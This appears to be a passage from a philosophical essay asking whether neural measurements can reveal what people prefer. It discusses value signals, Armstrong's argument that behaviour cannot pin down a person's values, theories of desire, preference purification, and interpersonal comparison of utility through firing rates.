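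He thinks such values are predictable because most of them depend on other values. An outcome's value is what it is worth in itself plus the difference it makes to other things the person values. His example is Miriam, who wants a flu vaccination only because she wants to avoid flu. Suppose flu is worth −10 to her and staying well is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%. Her expected loss falls from 3 to 1, so the vaccination is worth 2. Someone who knew how she felt about flu could work this out even if she had never heard of the vaccine.

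De Font-Reaulx points out that a utility function would include the value of 2 but not the reason for it. A reading of her brain's value areas would also leave out the reason. If flu died out, the vaccination would be worth nothing to her, but an observer who had only the number would still think she wanted it.

The method works best when an unfamiliar outcome affects familiar concerns. A scorpion threatens health, and nearly everyone values health. The method helps less with Paul's cases, because a new parent may discover something worth having in itself that she couldn't have reasoned her way to from her earlier values. Passive-use values don't fit the definition easily either. Someone who pays to protect a wilderness she will never see encounters the outcome only by hearing about it, and her judgement may depend on whether she hears that the project saved 200 birds or lost 400.

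The definition also gives troubling results when meeting an outcome changes the person judging it. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Deborah, is deciding when to conceive. She has a virus, and a child conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waited three months, her child would not face this risk. She would much rather wait, but if she conceived now, she would probably love that child so much that she would prefer having had that child to having had any other. The outcome she now wants to avoid therefore has a very high value when judged on meeting it. If she didn't wait, brain scans taken today and in five years might correctly show opposite preferences.

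## Whether brain data could settle what a person prefers

Even if both of Deborah's scans were accurate, she couldn't tell from them which preference to act on. Other objections to relying on brain data apply even to people whose preferences never change, and a better scanner wouldn't resolve those objections.

### Do economists need anything besides choices?

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, an essay that was circulating by 2006, that brain data has no bearing on economic theory. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

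1. Economic theories make claims about what people choose and none about what happens in their brains.
2. Evidence can refute a theory only if it conflicts with something the theory claims.
3. So evidence about the brain cannot refute an economic theory.

In a review for Econlib (2006), the economist Bryan Caplan accepts that evidence from one field cannot disprove a claim in another if the two really have different subjects. For example, nobody could disprove a theorem about prime numbers by studying cats. But he thinks Gul and Pesendorfer come close to separating economics from psychology by definition.

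Gul and Pesendorfer's first premise is also a doubtful description of what economists do. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues that economists already use evidence other than choices, because no choice procedure could reveal everything their theories contain. Harrison and Ross, in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, object that Gul and Pesendorfer arbitrarily dismiss some facts about how people process information but not others.

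Even if the premise is true, the conclusion only limits what economists need to study. When the shopper says she prefers fruit and then buys crisps, an economist who agrees with Gul and Pesendorfer records only the purchase. The shopper may still have a hidden preference for fruit, but the economist has no use for it.

Petracca warns against the opposite mistake of using neural data to define what counts as economic. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad concluded from their recordings of neurons that economic choice is essentially choice between goods, not actions. Petracca replies that this definition would leave out too many real decisions. A diner choosing between two wines may pick up the bottles, read the labels and ask for a taste, so her actions help determine what each wine is worth to her.

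Bernheim (2008), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, shares many of Gul and Pesendorfer's doubts but still sees a possible role for brain data. He describes the economist's usual task as finding out how a choice y depends on ordinary conditions x, such as prices, taxes and income. The choice also depends on conditions ω that the economist can't observe, so

y = f(x, ω).

Neuroeconomists try to break f into two steps. In their account, the conditions x and ω produce neural activity, z = Z(x, ω), and then the activity and the conditions together produce the choice, y = Y(z, x, ω).

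Suppose two neuroeconomists disagree about why people buy fewer crisps after a tax raises the price. If both theories predict that purchases will fall by 5%, an economist who wants to know the effect of the tax doesn't need to choose between them. If one predicts 5% and the other 15%, she can check the sales figures instead of scanning brains. Bernheim adds that a model of the brain contains unexplained parts of its own, like a Russian doll, and asks whether good economics requires a mastery of string theory.

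However, this argument works only if the sales figures exist. Bernheim notes that economists sometimes lack the data they need and rarely get it under ideal conditions. There are no sales figures for a tax that no government has tried, or for an unspoiled coastline. He thinks even an imperfect understanding of the brain might help in such cases, and he later worked with Smith on using brain scans to predict choices between snacks. Brain data could therefore be evidence about choices people haven't made, but that is no reason to trust a scan over an actual choice.

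### When the signal and the choice disagree

Researchers identify value signals by looking for brain activity that matches choices. If a signal later doesn't match a choice, they need some reason to think the signal is right.

Hayden and Niv argue that there is no outside reference point against which to measure value, and they call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem". Even if researchers found neurons whose firing matched value perfectly, as far as anyone could tell from choices, they would still have to show that the neurons encode value and not just the tendency to choose. That would take a case where the two measurably differ and the neurons follow value. To identify such a case, researchers would need a way to establish value without relying on choices, and Hayden and Niv think it is unclear what that could be.

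Suppose the shopper has a stable preference between any two snacks, and her choices match it 90% of the time. A brain signal that tracked her preferences perfectly would agree with 90% of her choices, while one that tracked her choices, including the mistakes, would agree with all of them. Researchers looking for the closest match to her choices would therefore pick the second signal, even though the first tracks her preferences better.

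Hayden and Niv suggest testing whether a brain signal stays the same when preferences change for reasons unrelated to reward, as when people learn to respond to a tone played with certain snacks. They report that in such studies, activity in the brain's value areas, particularly the orbitofrontal cortex, has changed along with preferences. These areas may therefore track preference instead of value. But to rule out that the snacks' value also changed, researchers would again need an independent measure of value.

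In *The Futile Search for True Utility*, Fumagalli (2013) distinguishes three notions of utility. Decision utility represents what people choose, experienced utility is how good or bad their experiences feel, and neural utility is a quantity that some neuroeconomists say the brain literally computes. Fumagalli doubts that economists should base their analyses on neural utility. Petracca summarises Fumagalli's case as showing that the neural notion has made the other two less definite.

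Suppose the shopper chooses crisps but enjoys fruit more. If a brain signal favours crisps, a researcher can say it measures decision utility, and if it favours fruit, that it measures experienced utility. The signal can settle what she prefers only if the researcher has a reason, before seeing the result, to say which of the two it should match.

One reply is that scientists faced a similar problem with temperature and solved it. The first people to make thermometers had no better instrument to check them against, but they could start with clear cases, such as melting ice and boiling water, and then trust the thermometer where their senses were unreliable. A deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes. Researchers could likewise test a value signal on choices where nobody doubts what the person prefers, then rely on it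 where her choices conflict.

Some choices are clearly mistakes, but not all of them are useful for testing whether brain data can show what a person prefers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, give the example of people who buy electricity on an unnecessarily expensive tariff. This is fairly safe to call a mistake, since the electricity is the same. But someone who has misread the tariffs believes that the expensive one is cheaper, so her value signal would probably be higher for it too. A slip of the hand would be a better test, because people who press the wrong button usually know at once that they did.

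The recordings from monkeys offered two juices in sequence come closest to what this reply requires. The monkeys' choices were biased toward the second juice, but the neural values were not. However, the uncertain choices involved the same juices as the clear ones. It is riskier to infer the value of a coastline from a signal that tracks the value of snacks, because the signal may not work for both. Khaw and colleagues, for example, did not find the usual value signal for environmental proposals.

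Physicists also tested thermometers beyond the clear cases. In the 1840s, Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, but air thermometers gave consistent readings even when the air inside them had different densities. A value signal should similarly rank options in the same order on different days and in different tasks. A signal that did so would be measuring something stable, though researchers would still need to show that this was the person's preference.

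Even a valid signal should overrule a choice only if it is more accurate than the choice. Suppose the shopper's choices match her preferences 90% of the time, a scan matches them 64% of the time, and the errors are independent. The scan and her choices will then agree about 61% of the time, which is close to the success rate of Smith's models. When they disagree, the scan will be right only about one time in six.

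### Many sets of values fit the same behaviour

Observers would face a further problem even if they knew everything a person would ever do. Stuart Armstrong illustrates it in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* with a simple agent called H. H can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1), and only an outsider can press a third button, X. H starts by pressing B(0) every turn and switches to its other button each time the outsider presses X.

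Suppose H runs for ten turns, and the outsider presses X once, after the fourth. H presses B(0) four times and B(1) six times. Armstrong describes three natural accounts of what H wants:

| What H wants | What pressing X does | H's score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| To press B(0) | Overrides H's wishes, like forced brain surgery | 4 |
| To press B(1) | Frees H from a constraint, like an annoying social obligation | 6 |
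| To press B(0) at first, and to switch with each press of X | Changes what H enjoys | 10 |

All three accounts predict the same behaviour. H is fully rational only in the third, but observers can't choose it on that basis unless they already know that H is rational.

The problem carries over to people because their reasoning is imperfect too. Armstrong represents a person's values by a reward function R, and the way she turns values into behaviour by a "planner" p. If π is everything she would do in every possible situation, a planner and a reward function fit her whenever

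p(R) = π.

Several very different pairs fit a shopper who often buys crisps and regrets it:

- She wants to be healthy and is sometimes too weak to resist crisps.
- She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, including the regretting.
- She is perfectly anti-rational, wants the opposite of everything she does, and always picks the worst option.
- She wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever her values were.

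Armstrong shows that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as scientists often do, doesn't help here. He measures the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the first and most plausible pair takes a million characters. Adding perhaps a thousand characters makes that program compute what the shopper would do in any situation. Another short addition defines a reward of 1 for doing that and 0 for doing anything else, which gives the perfectly rational pair. That pair therefore needs at most slightly more than a million characters, and may need far fewer. Reversing the signs gives the anti-rational pair and adds almost nothing to the program's length. Armstrong developed the argument with Sören Mindermann in a 2018 paper, where they conclude that observers have to add assumptions about people's values or reasoning that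 they can't get from behaviour.

Armstrong sets aside the brain's internal wiring, but remarks that we might learn more from it if we added further assumptions. H's program shows why we would need them. It contains a rule for switching buttons but no estimate of how good either button is. We could conclude from this that H wants nothing only if we assume that an agent can't want something without an internal estimate of its worth.

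One reader of the post proposed such an assumption, that an agent has a reward function if it predicts the results of its actions and picks the one it rates highest. Armstrong replied that his own solution uses this idea, but he had also given an example that shows its limits. If a chess program values its bishops too highly, it may want to keep them, or it may want to win and be badly programmed. Anyone can read the bishops' value in the code, but they can't tell from the code which description is right.

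The monkeys' bias toward the second juice is ambiguous in the same way. Researchers call it a bias because it arises after the OFC has registered the juices' values. But the monkey may like to take the latest offer, and its brain may add this preference at the comparison stage. The recordings show when the influence arises, but researchers can call it an error only if they assume that the earlier stage contains everything the monkey wants.

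Brain data does make some explanations much less plausible. Someone could defend the anti-rational account of the shopper by saying that her value signal represents badness and that her brain selects the worst option. But activity in the same areas also rises with how pleasant people find food, and the dopamine system helps them learn to repeat the actions that got them the food. Anyone defending the account would therefore have to reinterpret pleasure and learning too. We can reject it if we assume that people usually enjoy getting what they want and learn how to get it, which hardly anyone would dispute.

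Another reader suggested relying on learning alone. A toddler who can choose between a cricket and a cupcake might first eat the cricket and cry, but by the fiftieth time reliably take the cupcake and smile. We can infer that the child prefers the cupcake without assuming that the child is rational. This method can fail too, since the overtrained rat learned to keep working for food it no longer wanted. Neither assumption settles whether the shopper's pull toward crisps is one of her preferences or something that interferes with them.

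### Are preferences states of the reward system?

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder defends a theory that could answer this question, at least for desires. In *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), he observes that desires are linked to action, pleasure and reward, but argues that only the link to reward is essential. According to his theory, a person wants something for its own sake if her brain treats it as a reward when she perceives it or thinks it has happened. A reward here is whatever drives a certain kind of learning, which in people depends on dopamine neurons.

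We recognise desires by their typical effects, mainly that people act on them and feel pleased when they come true. Schroeder argues that the brain's reward system is the common cause of these effects. He concludes that desires are states of that system, using the same kind of reasoning that identifies water with H₂O. He does not think that desires are a readiness to act, since people can want things they cannot influence, such as good weather tomorrow.

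Schroeder's argument is weakest where it moves from identifying a common cause to a claim about what a desire consists in. We can imagine a woman who loses the ability to learn from reward but still worries about her children, makes plans for them and is delighted when they do well. It would be strange to say that she no longer wants them to be happy. Schroeder can reply that we should judge the theory by how well it explains real people, whose desires and reward learning go together. That is fair, but his theory then depends on how closely the two go together. If Berridge is right about addiction, dopamine can make people pursue a drug far more strongly than they enjoy it.

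Even if Schroeder is right, desires would be hard to read from a scan. Dopamine neurons respond mostly to surprise, so a mother who is certain that her child is safe would show little response to being told so, however much she cares. Researchers would need to know how her reward system would respond if the news were unexpected.

A theory of desire also does not by itself explain what a preference is. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, describes the common philosophical view that a preference is an all-things-considered judgement. In Daniel Hausman's version, someone prefers A to B if she judges A better after considering everything relevant.

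The man who visits his bad-tempered father every week might have a desire of strength 5 to rest at home, one of strength 3 to keep his father company and one of strength 4 to be a good son. If desires add up, he prefers to visit, by 7 to 5. If the strongest desire wins, he prefers to rest. A scan that measured all three desires perfectly wouldn't show which rule to use. On Hausman's account, the man prefers to visit if that is his overall judgement, whatever the sum.

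If a preference is a judgement, a brain scan could in principle detect it, since people make judgements with their brains. But to learn what the judgement looks like in a scan, researchers would have to ask people what they judge best. Those reports would then be the standard for checking the scan.

Thoma herself thinks that preferences in decision theory are just convenient descriptions of what people choose. People explain their actions by mentioning general desires, such as wanting some coffee, but decision theory needs preferences between much more detailed outcomes, such as drinking coffee in the morning when one isn't running late and there is enough left for one's flatmate. Thoma doubts that people have a separate mental state for each of these outcomes. Her account also covers habitual choices and the choices of rats and pigeons, without assuming that they involve judgement. If she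 is right, a scan might detect someone's desire for coffee, but it could not detect their preference as a further mental state, because there would be no such state.

### The rational agent inside

People who want to correct others' choices often assume that everyone has true preferences and sometimes fails to act on them. Behavioural economists have tried to infer these preferences from what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited thinking power and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues call this approach "preference purification", a term they take from Hausman. They object that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, without explaining how that agent forms its preferences.

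In a 1990 experiment, some students could choose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money. Others received a mug first and could then sell it back for the same amounts. Both groups could leave with the same things, but the median value of a mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. It seems irrational for the starting point to matter this much, but the gap doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high. A brain scan might accurately track the lower value in choosers and the higher one in sellers.

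Removing errors of reasoning may not reveal a true preference. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is at the front of the counter. They compare him with "SuperReasoner", who has Joe's tastes and feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, he can take whichever is at the front without making a mistake. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference between cake and fruit.

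Defenders of purification could identify the inner agent with slow, reflective thinking and the shell with fast, automatic responses. Muehlhauser's idea that the model-based system contains a hidden utility function is similar. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking evolved later and may mainly support the older, automatic processes, so there is no obvious reason for it to have a complete set of preferences of its own. They also cite Daniel Kahneman's point that psychologists need to explain rational choices as much as irrational ones.

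A story about the statistician Leonard Savage shows what can happen when someone does correct his own preferences. In the 1950s, Savage considered two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. He could describe each gamble as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
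| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Like many people, Savage at first preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. These preferences violate the independence condition. In each choice, both gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so those tickets shouldn't affect the decision. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4. Savage therefore asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He would not, so he switched to Gamble 3 and felt he had corrected an error.

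Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with what Savage did, but they doubt it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. He could have trusted his liking for Gamble 4 and given up Gamble 1 instead. If scans had shown that he valued Gamble 4 more before he thought it over and Gamble 3 more afterwards, both scans could have been accurate. The second would reveal his "true" preference only if we had already decided that his reasoning should override his initial liking.

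Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest aim, which they call regularisation. A doctor choosing a treatment may need to turn a patient's inconsistent answers into consistent numbers. She can do this without claiming that the patient already had those numbers in mind, just as an economist mapping unemployment may have to pick one address for someone with two homes. A brain scan could help the doctor estimate the numbers, but she would still decide how to resolve the inconsistencies.

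Even if a person had a true preference to find, researchers would need a further argument for treating neural data as authoritative. Fumagalli (2011), in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroeconomics*, supposes that researchers could measure neural utility accurately and asks why anyone should try to maximise it. He quotes Bernheim's remark that people often consider themselves better off with real autonomy and a firm grasp on reality, even if they must give up more pleasurable sensations. *(F)utility Exposed* (2022) concludes that neural measures could not directly inform judgements about welfare, even if researchers solved all the measurement problems.

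A scan could still inform such judgements indirectly, together with a moral premise. For example, if the shopper asked her friend to bring whatever the scan showed she would enjoy most, her request would give the friend a good reason to follow the scan.

### Firing rates as units of utility

Some people hope that brain data could also show how to weigh one person's preferences against another's. Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2011), raised this possibility in *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* while considering how a powerful AI could act on the values of all humanity. Suppose three friends are choosing a film and rank the options differently: the first ranks them comedy, drama, thriller; the second drama, thriller, comedy; and the third thriller, comedy, drama. Two of the three prefer the comedy to the drama, two prefer the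 drama to the thriller, and two prefer the thriller to the comedy, so each film loses a majority vote to another. Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings of three or more options breaks at least one of a few seemingly reasonable conditions, such as that no single person should dictate the result.

Muehlhauser argued that Arrow's conditions could all hold if people's preferences came in amounts instead of rankings. He thought neuroscience had found such amounts, with a natural unit of "action potentials per second", the number of impulses a neuron fires each second. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's problem remains unless the amounts are also comparable between people. The proposal therefore works only if one extra impulse per second represents the same strength of preference in everyone's brain.

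Suppose Ann's value neurons fire 20 times a second for a comedy and 10 for a drama, while Ben's fire 5 times for the comedy and 25 for the drama. The totals are 25 for the comedy and 35 for the drama, so they should watch the drama. Now suppose Ann's neurons fired three times as fast for everything, but the rest of her brain adjusted so that she made the same choices. The totals would be 65 for the comedy and 55 for the drama, so they should watch the comedy, although neither would choose differently.

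Range adaptation makes the problem worse. If human neurons adapt as monkeys' neurons do, a choice between two similar films could produce as large a difference in firing as a choice between two careers.

Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, replied that Arrow's theorem was not the main difficulty. Modern economists usually describe preferences with von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities, which already come in amounts but have no natural unit. A person's brain might use one of the infinitely many scales that fit her preferences, but Dai thought it "morally indefensible" to let that scale determine how much her preferences count relative to other people's.

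In other comments, Scott Alexander worried that the neural signal might reflect what people want instead of what they approve of. Another commenter imagined people who could modify their own brains. Someone who multiplied all her utilities by 100 would make the same decisions as before but have much more influence on any collective decision.
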